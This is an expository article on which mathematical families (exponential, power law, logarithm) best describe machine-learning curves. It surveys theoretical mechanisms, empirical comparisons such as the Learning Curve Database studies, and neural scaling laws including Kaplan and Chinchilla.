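Novikov replaces the sum with an integral and gets the same exponent, along with the constant in front. For $\beta=1$ the unmastered share is about $0.69/\sqrt n$. The exponent is always below 1, and is small when the tail of rare situations is heavy.

| Training examples | Unmastered share, 1,000 equally common situations | Unmastered share, Zipf with $\beta=1$ |
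|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.2% |

Both columns use the same learner. It learns the Zipf world much faster at first, because a few common situations make up most of that world, but takes much longer to finish.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same sum and exponent for a classifier that looks up labels it has seen before. Hutter also found that frequencies falling exponentially with rank still give a power law, with exponent 1.

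The curve's shape comes from how often the learner meets each situation in training, so a trainer who controls those frequencies can change it. If the trainer presents all $K$ situations equally often, each remains unmet after $n$ examples with probability $(1-1/K)^n$, and the curve is exponential however unequal the frequencies are in use. Novikov works through four situations that occur 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. After 2 examples, the expected mastered share is 57.5% with training at those natural frequencies and 43.8% with equal ones. After 20 examples, equal frequencies are ahead, with 99.7% against 97.6%. In a proposal for future work, *Effective Frontiers* (2026) suggests that pruning the training data could improve the scaling exponents of neural networks for a similar reason, by making rare patterns a larger part of the data.

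### Skills in place of situations

A learner that only memorises cannot handle a case it has never met. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes this objection to explanations based on memorisation, and instead models data built from a hierarchy of features. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider skills instead of situations. They suppose that a neural network learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or ability, called quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If these frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent $\alpha+1$, the excess loss after the network has learned the first $m$ quanta is proportional to $m^{-\alpha}$.

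Two further assumptions give learning curves. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls as model size to the power $-\alpha$. If the network needs some minimum number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, the excess loss falls as dataset size to the power $-\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. Both powers depend on the Zipf exponent.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to report whether a particular set of three bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones, and the subtasks appeared with Zipf frequencies. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The predicted exponents were only roughly right. For loss against training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured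 one was about 0.45, because the rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected.

The evidence from language is weaker. The team measured the loss of seven Pythia models, language models trained on the same text, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083 for all but the largest model, which was off the line. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with rank with a slope of about $-1.08$. To check, the team sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to depend on the same parts of the network, and the group sizes fell with a slope of $-1.24$. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same method gave about $-1.1$ on the artificial task, where they knew the slope was $-1.4$, so this test could hardly have contradicted the theory. They also found that the loss on most tokens improves at several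 model sizes rather than in one jump, so the theory has to assume that most predictions draw on many quanta.

### The classical rates

Some power laws do not depend on rare cases. An estimate of a coin's bias from $n$ tosses typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, because the random errors of separate tosses partly cancel. If the loss is quadratic near its minimum, as log loss is, the excess loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as $1/n$. Hutter points out that these two rates apply to virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters and more examples than parameters. In Amari's analysis of learning from noisy labels, which Viering and Loog describe, the excess log loss for maximum-likelihood fitting is about $d/(2n)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

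For a classifier trained on $n$ examples, the classical bound on excess error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ in general, and to $1/n$ (times a logarithm) when one of the available rules is perfect. Assumptions that limit the noise near the boundary between classes give exponents between 1/2 and 1.

Neither rate accounts for the exponents well below 1/2 that large neural networks often show. Hutter conjectures that such exponents require data of unlimited complexity, so that there is always something new to learn. High-dimensional data can also make the exponent small. For functions with $s$ derivatives in $d$ dimensions, the best rate a learner can guarantee is $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. With $s=2$, the exponent is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and about 0.04 in 100.

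### Difficulties spread over orders of magnitude

A logarithm needs a steady supply of new things to learn at every scale of effort. Suppose that a test covers many skills equally, and that a skill of difficulty $T$ is still unlearned after $n$ examples with probability $e^{-n/T}$. Suppose also that the difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude between $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$, so that as many skills lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. Write $\Lambda=\ln(T_{\max}/T_{\min})$ for the width of that range. Averaging over the skills, the marginal return is

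$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\int_{T_{\min}}^{T_{\max}}\frac{e^{-n/T}}{T}\,\frac{dT}{T}=\frac{e^{-n/T_{\max}}-e^{-n/T_{\min}}}{\Lambda\,n}$$

When $n$ is far above $T_{\min}$ and far below $T_{\max}$, the numerator is close to 1, so the marginal return is about $1/(\Lambda n)$. This is the slope of the logarithmic curve $a+b\ln n$ with $b=1/\Lambda$.

Accuracy stops growing logarithmically when the learner reaches the hardest skills, because $e^{-n/T_{\max}}$ then falls towards zero. If the difficulties run from 100 examples to 100 million, each tenfold increase in the middle of the range adds almost 17 percentage points. Going from 1 million examples to 10 million adds 16.0 points, from 10 million to 100 million adds 11.6, and from 100 million to 1 billion adds only 1.6. Someone who measured accuracy only up to a few million examples would see a nearly straight line on a log axis, with no sign that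 it later flattens.

Novikov's sum gives the same curve when $\beta$ is zero and the number of situations is finite. The probability of situation $k$ is then $1/(kH)$, where $H$ is the sum $1+1/2+\dots+1/K$, and each doubling of rank covers about the same share of all cases. With a million situations, $H$ is about 14.4, and each doubling of the examples adds roughly 4.8 points until the learner has seen around 14 million. The same learner therefore follows an exponential when all situations are equally frequent, a power law when their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with positive $\beta$, and a logarithm in this borderline case. This fits the formulas because the exponent $\beta/(1+\beta)$ goes to zero with $\beta$, and the logarithm is the limit of the power law as its exponent goes to zero.

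### Averages of exponentials

All these sums are averages of exponentials with different rates. Any such average still gives a concave accuracy curve, but it is not itself an exponential. Suppose two people start with the same error, and one halves their remaining error every 5 trials while the other takes 50. Their average error takes 13 trials to halve, then another 37, then another 50. Each person's rate stays constant, but the average slows because the fast learner soon has almost no error left and the remaining error is mostly the slow learner's.

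With a suitable spread of rates, the slowing never stops. If the rates $\lambda$ follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like or skewed distribution over positive numbers) with shape $a$ and scale $b$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda n}\right]=(1+bn)^{-a}$$

This is the shifted power law POW4, with exponent $a$ and shift $1/b$. The shape $a$ is the square of the ratio of the rates' mean to their standard deviation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the exponent is 1. If it is a tenth of the mean, the exponent is 100, and the curve is almost exactly exponential over any practical range.

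Novikov applies the formula to the training of a single model as well as to groups of people. Near the bottom of a smooth loss surface, the error of gradient descent splits into independent components, one along each direction of curvature, and each decays exponentially at a rate set by that curvature. If the initial error is gamma-distributed over the curvatures, the model's learning curve over the training run is a power law.

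Psychologists have argued for a century about which family learning curves follow. Their curves usually show how the time or error on a practised task falls with repetition, not accuracy on unseen data, but the mathematics is the same. *Seer* (Kadie, 1995) describes the early history. In 1919 Thurstone compared 40 curve shapes on data from people learning to type and preferred a hyperbola, which is a power law with exponent 1. In 1978 Mazur and Hastie reviewed 75 years of debate, tested the hyperbola against the exponential on a word-recall task, and also chose the hyperbola. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom argued that a power law of practice holds across a very wide range of skills, and most of the field agreed for two decades.

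In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort replied that the evidence for the power law came mostly from averaged data. They fitted power and exponential curves to 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments, grouped into 40 data sets. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and averaging shifted the results towards the power law.

This is strong evidence against reading an individual's curve off a group average, but it does not show that individuals can never follow a power law. When someone practises many component skills at once, their overall learning curve is also an average. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) derives both curves from a single model of one learner. If the rate of learning depends only on the gap between present skill and the difficulty of the task, the gap closes exponentially.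 If the rate also depends on elapsed time, the gap can close as a power law. For instance, when the share of the gap that closes per unit of time is $c/t$, the gap shrinks as $t^{-c}$.

### What the best possible learner can achieve

All the mechanisms so far assume a particular learner. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, ask how fast any learner could improve, given only the set of rules that might be true. Their setting has two labels and random examples, and it is "realizable", which means that the set contains rules with error as close to zero as one likes. For every such set of three or more rules, they prove that exactly one of three cases holds:

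- The best learners have error that falls exponentially with the number of examples.
- The best learners have error that falls as $1/n$.
- No rate is safe to promise. The error of a good learner still goes to zero, but for any promised rate, however slow, some source of data will break it.

The constants in these rates may depend on the source of the data. The older theory of PAC learning uses a single guarantee that covers every source, which can make exponential learning look much slower. Suppose a learner errs only on one kind of case, which has probability $\varepsilon$, and stops erring once it has seen an example of it. Its expected error after $n$ examples is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls exponentially for every fixed $\varepsilon$. But the worst $\varepsilon$ for $n$ examples is $1/(n+1)$, where the error is about $1/(en)$, so the guarantee across all sources falls only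 as $1/n$, though no single source has that curve.

Thresholds show the difference between the exponential and $1/n$ cases. If the threshold must be a whole number, the learner is certain of it once it has seen the numbers on either side, and the chance of missing one of them shrinks exponentially. If the threshold can be any real number, some gap always remains between the nearest examples on either side, and the best rate is $1/n$. The formal condition uses a Littlestone tree, a tree of points in which every sequence of yes-or-no labels down the tree agrees with some rule in the set. If no infinite Littlestone tree exists, the rate is exponential. If one exists, the rate is $1/n$, with one exception. No rate can be guaranteed if there is also an infinite tree in which each node has one more point than the node above it and every combination of labels for those points remains possible.

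The Zipf learner belongs in this last case, because any labelling of its situations might be true. Its power law, with an exponent below 1, comes from the frequencies of the situations and not from the rules it may choose from, so the theorem is compatible with exponents such as 1/3 that are not on its list. The theorem does not cover noisy labels, which most real problems have. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends it to any bounded number of labels, still without noise. The theorem also describes only the best learners. Bousquet and colleagues give examples in which exponential learning is possible, but a learner that picks any rule consistent with its data can be arbitrarily slow.

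### One curve, many causes

There are at least two further explanations for the power laws of language models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that the further apart two words are, the less the first helps to predict the second. With more training text, a model can detect weaker correlations and so use context from further back. If the correlations fall as distance to the power $-\beta$ (a different quantity from Novikov's $\beta$), and the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as context length to the power $-\gamma$, then the excess loss falls as dataset size to the power $-\gamma/(2\beta)$. They measured both exponents on a collection of short stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the predictions closely matched how the loss fell in models they trained from scratch on each.

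Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent hardly depends on the data. They attribute it to the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As predictions become more certain, the softmax weakens the signal that drives learning, and the excess loss falls in proportion to training time to the power $-1/3$. Formulas with this exponent fit the published losses of three families of language models. When each token is used only once, Liu and Gore expect the excess loss to fall with dataset size at the same exponent.

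These two accounts make different predictions, and both match their data. Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by a fixed dataset, while Liu and Gore study training on a continuous stream of new text. Liu and Gore's formula implies an exponent of 1/3 for model size. They fitted it to the Pythia models, among others, where Michaud and colleagues had measured 0.083. Much of the difference arises because Liu and Gore subtract an irreducible loss before fitting the power law, while 0.083 is the slope of the loss with nothing subtracted.

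Novikov concludes from such cases that the shape of a learning curve does not reveal the structure of the system that produced it. An exponent of 1/2 against the number of examples could come from a Zipf world with $\beta=1$, from a fixed model averaging out noise, or from a group of exponential learners whose rates have a standard deviation 1.4 times their mean. To tell these apart, a researcher has to do more than vary the amount of training, for example make all situations equally frequent, remove the noise from the labels, or plot each learner separately.

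## Which family fits best when accuracy is plotted against dataset size?

Several mechanisms can produce the same family of curve, so most researchers have tried to settle the question by measurement. They train a learner on increasingly large samples, fit several formulas to the resulting curve and see which comes closest. The power law has fitted best most often, but the logarithm fitted best in one comparison and the exponential in another, which covered 86 datasets.

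A formula's distance from the data can be measured at the points used to set its constants, which gives its fit, or at larger dataset sizes that were not used, which gives its prediction error. Most of these comparisons plot error instead of accuracy.

### Small comparisons, 1999 to 2012

Frey and Fisher used C4.5, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the examples on one feature at a time, then prunes the branches that do not help. Their 14 datasets came from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine-learning research. Gu, Hu and Liu (2001), Singh (2005), Last (2007), and Kolachina and colleagues (2012) made further comparisons. The table uses the formula names from the Learning Curve Database and follows the review by Viering and Loog.

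| Comparison | Learners and data | Formulas compared | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Fisher | C4.5 on 14 datasets | POW2, EXP2, LOG2, straight line | POW2, on 12 datasets |
| Gu, Hu and Liu | C4.5 and logistic regression on 8 larger datasets | POW2, POW3, LOG2, VAP3, MMF4, WBL4 | POW3 |
| Singh | Decision trees, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and neural networks on 4 datasets | POW2, EXP2, LOG2, straight line | LOG2, on 3 datasets |
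| Last | Decision trees | POW2, EXP2, LOG2, straight line | POW2 |
| Kolachina and colleagues | Machine translation in 30 settings | POW3, POW4, EXP3, EXP4, EXPP3, ILOG2 | POW3 |

Frey and Fisher, Singh, and Last used only formulas that cannot level off at an error above zero. This handicaps the exponential much more than the power law. Suppose error is 40% with 100 examples and 22% with 1,000, and then levels off near 20%. A POW2 curve through the two measurements gives 12% at 10,000 examples, which is too low but not absurd. An EXP2 curve through the same measurements gives 0.06%. POW2's success on 12 of 14 datasets is therefore poor evidence against an exponential that can level off above zero.

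Gu, Hu and Liu added the floor, and POW3 predicted best overall, ahead of the four-parameter MMF4 and WBL4. They did not test whether its lead could be due to chance.

Only Singh's result favours the logarithm, and Singh did not consider it conclusive, partly because the fitting concentrated on the first part of each curve, where a missing floor matters little. Neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes) followed a power law more often, while decision trees were closer to a logarithm. With four datasets, this difference could easily be due to the choice of data. Kalandadze (2023) reports in *A Comparative Analysis of Learning Curve Models and their Applicability* that Last again found the power law best for decision trees, with one exception that followed an exponential.

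Kolachina and colleagues included a ceiling in every model they compared, which made their comparison of the power-law and exponential families fairer. They preferred the power law POW3 to the exponential EXP3, but they were modelling translation quality scored with BLEU, not classification accuracy.

In *In Search of Best Learning Curve Model*, Nguyen (2022) objects that Frey and Fisher, and also Singh, compared formulas by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measurements that a formula accounts for, because its usual interpretation holds only for linear models. Viering and Loog add that Frey and Fisher, Singh, and Last seem to have fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the errors. That method treats predicting a 3% error when the measured error is 2% as seriously as predicting 30% when it is 20%, so the fitted constants do not minimise the gap between predicted and measured error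 in percentage points.

### Opposite results from one research group

*Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm* (Brumen, Rozman and colleagues, 2014) found that the exponential fit best by a wide margin. The team ran C4.5 on 121 datasets, starting with 50 examples and adding 10 at a time. At each size they used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the sample into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They fitted a power law and an exponential, each with a floor, as well as a logarithm and a straight line.

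The team kept the 86 datasets on which all four formulas gave a statistically significant fit. The exponential had the lowest mean squared error (the average squared difference between formula and measurement) on 64 of them, the power law on 13, the straight line on 6 and the logarithm on 3. The team took this as support for Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort's view that individual learners follow exponentials.

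The score of 64 to 13 is less reliable than it looks. When two formulas are fitted to the same measurements, the one with the lower squared error always has the higher $R^2$. Yet on the ada_agnostic dataset the power law has both the higher $R^2$ (0.65 against 0.63) and the higher squared error (0.000285 against 0.000213), and the same happens on analcatdata_authorship. At least some of the $R^2$ and squared-error figures must therefore come from different fits or calculations. The power law also has the higher $R^2$ on several of the longer curves, for example 0.98 against 0.90 on letter recognition, but on a still larger set of chess endgames the exponential's is higher, at 0.96 against 0.91.

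Seven years later Brumen and colleagues found the reverse. They used 130 datasets and four learners: decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence for a class. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and added 25 training examples at a time. They then fitted a power law, an exponential and a logarithm to each curve, each with an added constant.

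The tests on whole curves cover 352 cases. The paper gives the possible total as 390, multiplying datasets by formulas, but four learners on 130 datasets would give 520. The power law fitted best, followed by the exponential and then the logarithm, and all the differences were statistically significant. The paper used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two formulas curve by curve and gives more weight to larger differences. The reported statistic of 4.90 for the power law against the exponential implies that about 65% of the total weight favours the power law. This is a clear lead, but the exponential still fitted many curves better.

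The logarithm came last largely because it is a limiting case of the power law, so the power law's best fit can never be worse on the same points. The test statistic for this pair is 16.28, about the largest that 352 curves can produce, so the power law fit better on practically every curve. The order stayed the same when Brumen and colleagues used an adjusted $R^2$ that penalises the extra constant.

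They then fitted the formulas to the first quarter, half and three quarters of each curve:

| Part of the curve used | Curves | Fit to that part | Error over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 228 | No significant difference between power law and exponential | Power law ahead by adjusted $R^2$, no significant difference by squared error |
| First half | 261 | Power law ahead | Power law ahead |
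| First three quarters | 276 | Power law ahead | Power law ahead |

The logarithm came last in every row. In the first quarter of a curve, fit could not distinguish the power law from the exponential. The shortest of these quarters had only five points to estimate three constants. The last column is a mild test of prediction, because the whole curve includes the points used to estimate the constants. For a formula fitted to the first three quarters, these were three quarters of the points on which the team judged it.

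The two studies differ in their learners, test method, step size and statistics, so the reversal cannot be attributed to any one of these. The later paper does not break its results down by learner, so C4.5 may still follow an exponential more often than the other three learners.

### The Learning Curve Database

The largest comparison came from Mohr and colleagues, who built LCDB 1.0 partly because earlier work had used few learners, few datasets or few formulas. It holds curves for 20 classifiers on 246 datasets, all run with the software's default settings. Training sizes start at 16 and grow by a factor of about 1.4, and each point is an average over 25 splits of the data. The team fitted the 15 rising or falling formulas to the start of each curve and used a horizontal line from the last measured value as a baseline.

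They ranked all 16 models on every curve, from 1 for the best to 16 for the worst. The table gives average ranks for a selection. The second column shows ranks for fitting the points used in the fit, and the others show ranks for predicting the error at the largest training size from measurements up to a given share of that size.

| Formula | Fit to points used | Predicted from 5% | Predicted from 20% | Predicted from 80% | All predictions |
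|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POW2 | 11.89 | 9.28 | 10.46 | 11.02 | 10.32 |
| EXP2 | 13.65 | 14.68 | 15.05 | 14.40 | 14.89 |
| LOG2 | 11.51 | 8.72 | 9.48 | 10.24 | 9.58 |
| POW3 | 7.67 | 7.41 | 7.00 | 7.34 | 7.26 |
| EXP3 | 8.60 | 8.23 | 8.98 | 9.48 | 8.75 |
| EXPD3 | 7.02 | 7.88 | 8.47 | 8.53 | 8.18 |
| POW4 | 3.28 | 6.48 | 5.98 | 5.65 | 5.95 |
| MMF4 | 2.64 | 6.91 | 6.10 | 5.59 | 6.08 |
| WBL4 | 3.76 | 7.28 | 6.58 | 6.12 | 6.58 |
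| EXP4 | 4.07 | 7.14 | 6.70 | 6.25 | 6.71 |
| Last measured value | 15.58 | 7.27 | 6.77 | 5.16 | 6.34 |

Adding a floor helps both families, but it helps the exponential more. Moving from EXP2 to EXP3 improves the average rank for prediction by about six places, while moving from POW2 to POW3 improves it by three.

EXP3 and EXPD3 are the same curve, but their overall ranks differ by 0.57 because of numerical fitting alone. The 0.13 gap between POW4 and MMF4 is therefore too small to rank one above the other. POW3 leads the exponential by a larger margin, 0.92 even against EXPD3, the closer of the two versions.

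EXPD3 fits the points it is given better than POW3 does, but it predicts worse at every cutoff. An exponential can closely fit a curve that is still improving and then level off just beyond the last measurement, while a power law through the same points keeps improving. The 2014 result for C4.5 was based only on fit, so a power law could still predict better.

Four-parameter formulas have a large advantage in fitting the measured points and a smaller one in prediction. They clearly outperform most others only when the measurements extend beyond about 20% of the full training size. Below that, POW3, ILOG2 and LOGPOW3 are hard to distinguish from them. Mohr and colleagues conclude that MMF4 was best overall, with WBL4 a close second, although POW4 has a slightly better average rank. The results differ because an average rank depends on which other formulas are compared, whereas their conclusion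 rests on pairwise tests that also account for the size of each difference.

Given 80% of the data, the best prediction of accuracy on the full dataset is the last measured value, because many curves are nearly flat by then and a quarter more data doesn't change accuracy much.

### Formulas against other predictors

A formula predicts the rest of a learning curve from its beginning alone. An alternative is to use the same learner's curves on other datasets. This method finds the four datasets where the learner's curves most resemble the partial curve, rescales those curves to match it, and averages their accuracy at the target size. Kielhöfer (2024) tested the method on LCDB 1.0 against MMF4 and the last measured value in *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts*. Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn (2024) also published the work as a paper, *Learning Curve Extrapolation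 Methods Across Extrapolation Settings*.

When this method predicted accuracy at 4,096 examples from a single measurement at 16, it was off by about 10 percentage points on average. It did better than both alternatives as long as the largest measured size was below roughly a tenth to a fifth of the target size. Beyond that, MMF4 was slightly better at predicting the accuracy itself. It did poorly when a learner's accuracy dipped at small sizes before rising, because it continued the curve downwards.

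The results changed when the task was to predict which of two learners would be better at the target size. MMF4 never did better than choosing the learner that was ahead at the last measurement, however early that measurement was. Choosing the leader assumes that the two curves will not cross, and it was at least as good as MMF4 for about three quarters of the pairs. So an accurate formula for each curve is not necessarily a good way to choose between learners.

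In 2023 Adriaensen and colleagues introduced LC-PFN, a neural network trained on many example learning curves. Given the start of a new curve, it outputs a probability distribution for the rest. They built it for training-run curves, but in 2024 Viering and colleagues retrained it on dataset-size curves from LCDB 1.0. The new version beat the original in 78% to 80% of cases.

In *Extrapolating Learning Curves*, Cazacu (2025) compared such a network with POW4, MMF4 and WBL4 on LCDB 1.1, a newer database from Yan and colleagues with 265 datasets and 24 learners. According to Cazacu, about 14% of its curves are significantly ill-behaved. The network was trained on 1.5 million curves, most of them stretched or compressed copies of real ones.

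POW4 had the best average rank, followed by MMF4, the network and WBL4. The network differed significantly from all three formulas, which did not differ significantly from one another. It ranked second when given 10%, 30% or 50% of a curve, and lower when given more. MMF4 was slightly ahead of POW4 only when 90% of the curve was available.

Surprisingly, the network ranked last on datasets and learners that were in its training data. Cazacu suspects the design is to blame. The network trained only on curves of exactly 80 points, although real curves vary in length, and for only about an hour on one graphics processor. The experiment shows that a small network of this kind does not beat a four-parameter formula, but it gives little evidence about how a larger one trained on curves of all lengths would do.

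Cazacu also sorted the learners by the typical shape of their curves. POW4 was slightly better for learners whose curves are flat or convex in error, and MMF4 was slightly better for learners whose curves often have a peak or a dip. Neither formula can produce a peak or a dip, so for the second group the comparison only shows which one fits less poorly.

### Where the disagreements come from

The choice of dataset sizes at which accuracy is measured affects which formula looks best. On a dataset of 10,000 examples, starting at 50 and adding 10 at a time, as the 2014 C4.5 study did, puts about nine tenths of the points above 1,000 examples. The spacing in LCDB 1.0 puts only about a third there. Even spacing therefore favors a formula that fits the long flat part of the curve, whereas geometric spacing gives each doubling of dataset size equal weight. According to Kielhöfer, Mohr and colleagues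 then gave each point about as much weight in the fitting as all the smaller sizes together, which shifted the balance back toward large sizes. Singh, by contrast, was concerned about the early part of the curve.

Noise matters most at small dataset sizes, where the families differ most. Tenfold cross-validation on 50 examples calculates each error rate from 50 test predictions. If the true error is 20%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points, and repeating the procedure on the same 50 examples does not reduce it. LCDB 1.0 uses a separate test set of up to 5,000 cases and averages over 25 splits.

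Averaging cannot explain why the two studies by Brumen and colleagues found different curves. Heathcote and colleagues found in people that averaging turns exponentials into power laws, but Brumen and colleagues' 2014 curves were averages over ten test parts and followed an exponential, while their 2021 curves came from a single split and followed a power law.

Every large comparison also leaves out some curves, and the omissions aren't neutral:

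- In 2014, Brumen and colleagues dropped 35 of their 121 datasets. On two of them, pc3 and jm1, the exponential gave a significant fit and the power law did not. On another, analcatdata_reviewer, both did, but the logarithm and the straight line failed.
- In 2021, the three-way tests could not include a curve if the fitting failed for any formula, so a failure by the power law alone did not count against it. Brumen and colleagues had also chosen steps of 25 examples because finer ones made many curves ill-behaved.
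- Mohr and colleagues discarded fits with a mean squared error above 100, an enormous miss for an error rate that lies between 0 and 1.

The choice of score can reverse a result on the same data. Nguyen refitted the curves in LCDB 1.0 with better starting values for the constants and removed 1.3% of the fits as outliers. POW4 had the best average rank. By average absolute error, on curves rescaled to run from 0 to 1, predicting the last measured value was best at 0.204, followed by MMF4 at 0.244, POW4 at 0.259, POW3 at 0.305 and EXP3 at 0.312. Nguyen attributes the difference to occasional very bad fits. A formula can predict values far from the data, which raises its average error, while the last measured value always stays within the range of the curve. Someone relying on a single prediction may reasonably care more about these large errors than about ranks.

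Kalandadze compared median errors using the original LCDB fits and found that MMF4 and EXP4 beat POW4 for all 20 learners, whereas Nguyen had ranked the power law above them. Kalandadze replaced infinite errors with a fixed large number and outliers with interpolated values, while Nguyen had refitted the curves because many of the original fits seemed inadequate. Much of the difference in results between four-parameter formulas may therefore come from the fitting procedures.

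Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the problems. Nguyen found that predicting the last measured value worked better than every formula for two kinds of discriminant analysis (simple methods that model each class as a bell-shaped cloud) and one version of naive Bayes. POW2 had the best average rank on Nguyen's curves for regression (predicting numbers instead of classes), which covered five learners on ten datasets.

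Viering and Loog describe an older experiment with neural networks on four artificial tasks that the networks could represent perfectly. The two tasks with binary inputs gave exponential curves, and the two with real-valued inputs gave power laws, though the experimenters noted that the better fit was not always significantly better. Whether a straight boundary could separate the classes made no difference. The pattern resembles Bousquet and colleagues' result that thresholds can be learned exponentially fast over whole numbers but not over real numbers. Real datasets often mix both kinds of input, and few of the comparisons sort their curves by input type.

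## What do large neural scaling studies show about the shape?

Most of the learners and many of the datasets in those comparisons were small. Since 2017, several teams have trained neural networks across many orders of magnitude of data, model size and compute. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on this kind of scaling and found that 45 fit a power law. Researchers can choose a formula by intuition, from an earlier paper or from existing code, so the count shows how popular the power law is more than how often it has fit better than another formula.

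### From a logarithm to power laws

The best-known early result comes from *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun and colleagues, 2017), which concluded that performance grows logarithmically with the amount of training data. The team trained image classifiers on random subsets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million photographs with noisy, automatically generated labels. They then used each classifier as the starting point for an object detector, a system that finds and names the things in a picture. The detector's score rose by roughly the same amount with each roughly threefold increase in photographs. The amount of data here is the number of photographs used to train the starting classifier. The set of labelled pictures for the detection task stayed the same size.

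Four training sizes are too few to establish that a curve is logarithmic. Between 10 and 300 million photographs, a logarithm and a saturating power law with exponent 0.1 that agree at both ends differ in the middle by only about 4% of the total rise, or 0.2 points if the score climbs 5 points. Sun and colleagues also found that deeper networks gained more from the extra photographs, so model size limited the gains on some of their curves.

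Later work with more data and larger models found a curve that levels off. Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained image models on up to 3 billion photographs. They modeled classification error as a function of compute with a shifted power law plus a floor, which the Learning Curve Database calls POW4.

Hestness and colleagues had already reported power laws in 2017, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on growing subsets of data, and in all four domains the error or loss fell along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. The exponents ran from about 0.07 to 0.35, with language modelling improving most slowly and images and speech fastest. They expected each line to bend at both ends, because a model trained on a small dataset does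 little better than guessing, and one trained on a very large dataset approaches the irreducible error. Their results show that a power law describes the middle of the curve well, but they did not fit a logarithm or an exponential to the same points, so another formula might fit equally well.

Halving the excess error takes about 7 times as much data when the exponent is 0.35, but about 20,000 times as much when it is 0.07. The table uses an exponent of 0.1 for a language model whose excess loss is 0.4 after a billion tokens.

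| Training tokens | Excess loss | Loss removed by the next billion tokens, at the current slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1 trillion | 0.20 | 0.00002 |
| 1 quadrillion | 0.10 | 0.00000001 |

Halving the excess loss takes about 1,000 times as much data, and the marginal return falls about 2,000-fold over that range because it is proportional to the excess loss divided by the amount of data. The return from each tenfold increase in data declines much more slowly. The first three increases reduce the loss by 0.082, 0.065 and 0.052, which is close to the equal steps of a logarithmic curve, so noise or a narrow range of data can easily hide the difference between a power law and a logarithm.

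### Two laws for language models

Hestness and colleagues varied the data. Kaplan and colleagues, in their 2020 study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied model size and compute as well, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens. With $M$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens, their formula for the loss is

$$L(M,D)=\left[\left(\frac{M_0}{M}\right)^{\alpha_M/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_0}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

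Here $M_0$ and $D_0$ are fitted constants, and the exponents are $\alpha_M\approx0.076$ and $\alpha_D\approx0.103$. If the model is so large that the first term vanishes, the loss is proportional to $D^{-0.103}$. If data is unlimited, it is proportional to $M^{-0.076}$. For a model of fixed size, the first term is constant, so the loss levels off as the dataset grows. Compute is proportional to $MD$, and the formula implies that for a fixed compute budget the loss is lowest when the two terms stay in a constant ratio, which makes $D$ grow as $M^{0.74}$. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised spending most additional compute on larger models.

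Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and wrote the loss as a floor plus two separate power laws:

$$L(M,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A}{M^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Their constants were $L_\infty=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $\alpha=0.34$, $B=410.7$ and $\beta=0.28$. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. In their analysis, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and the formula gives the following for changes around that point.

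| Model and data | Model-size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Twice the data | 0.084 | 0.134 | 1.908 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.919 |
| Both doubled, for four times the compute | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.890 |
| Unlimited data | 0.084 | 0 | 1.774 |

Both laws describe diminishing returns to data, model size and compute. If a team always splits its compute optimally between model size and data, the excess loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' law falls as compute to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about $-0.15$. Halving the excess loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute.

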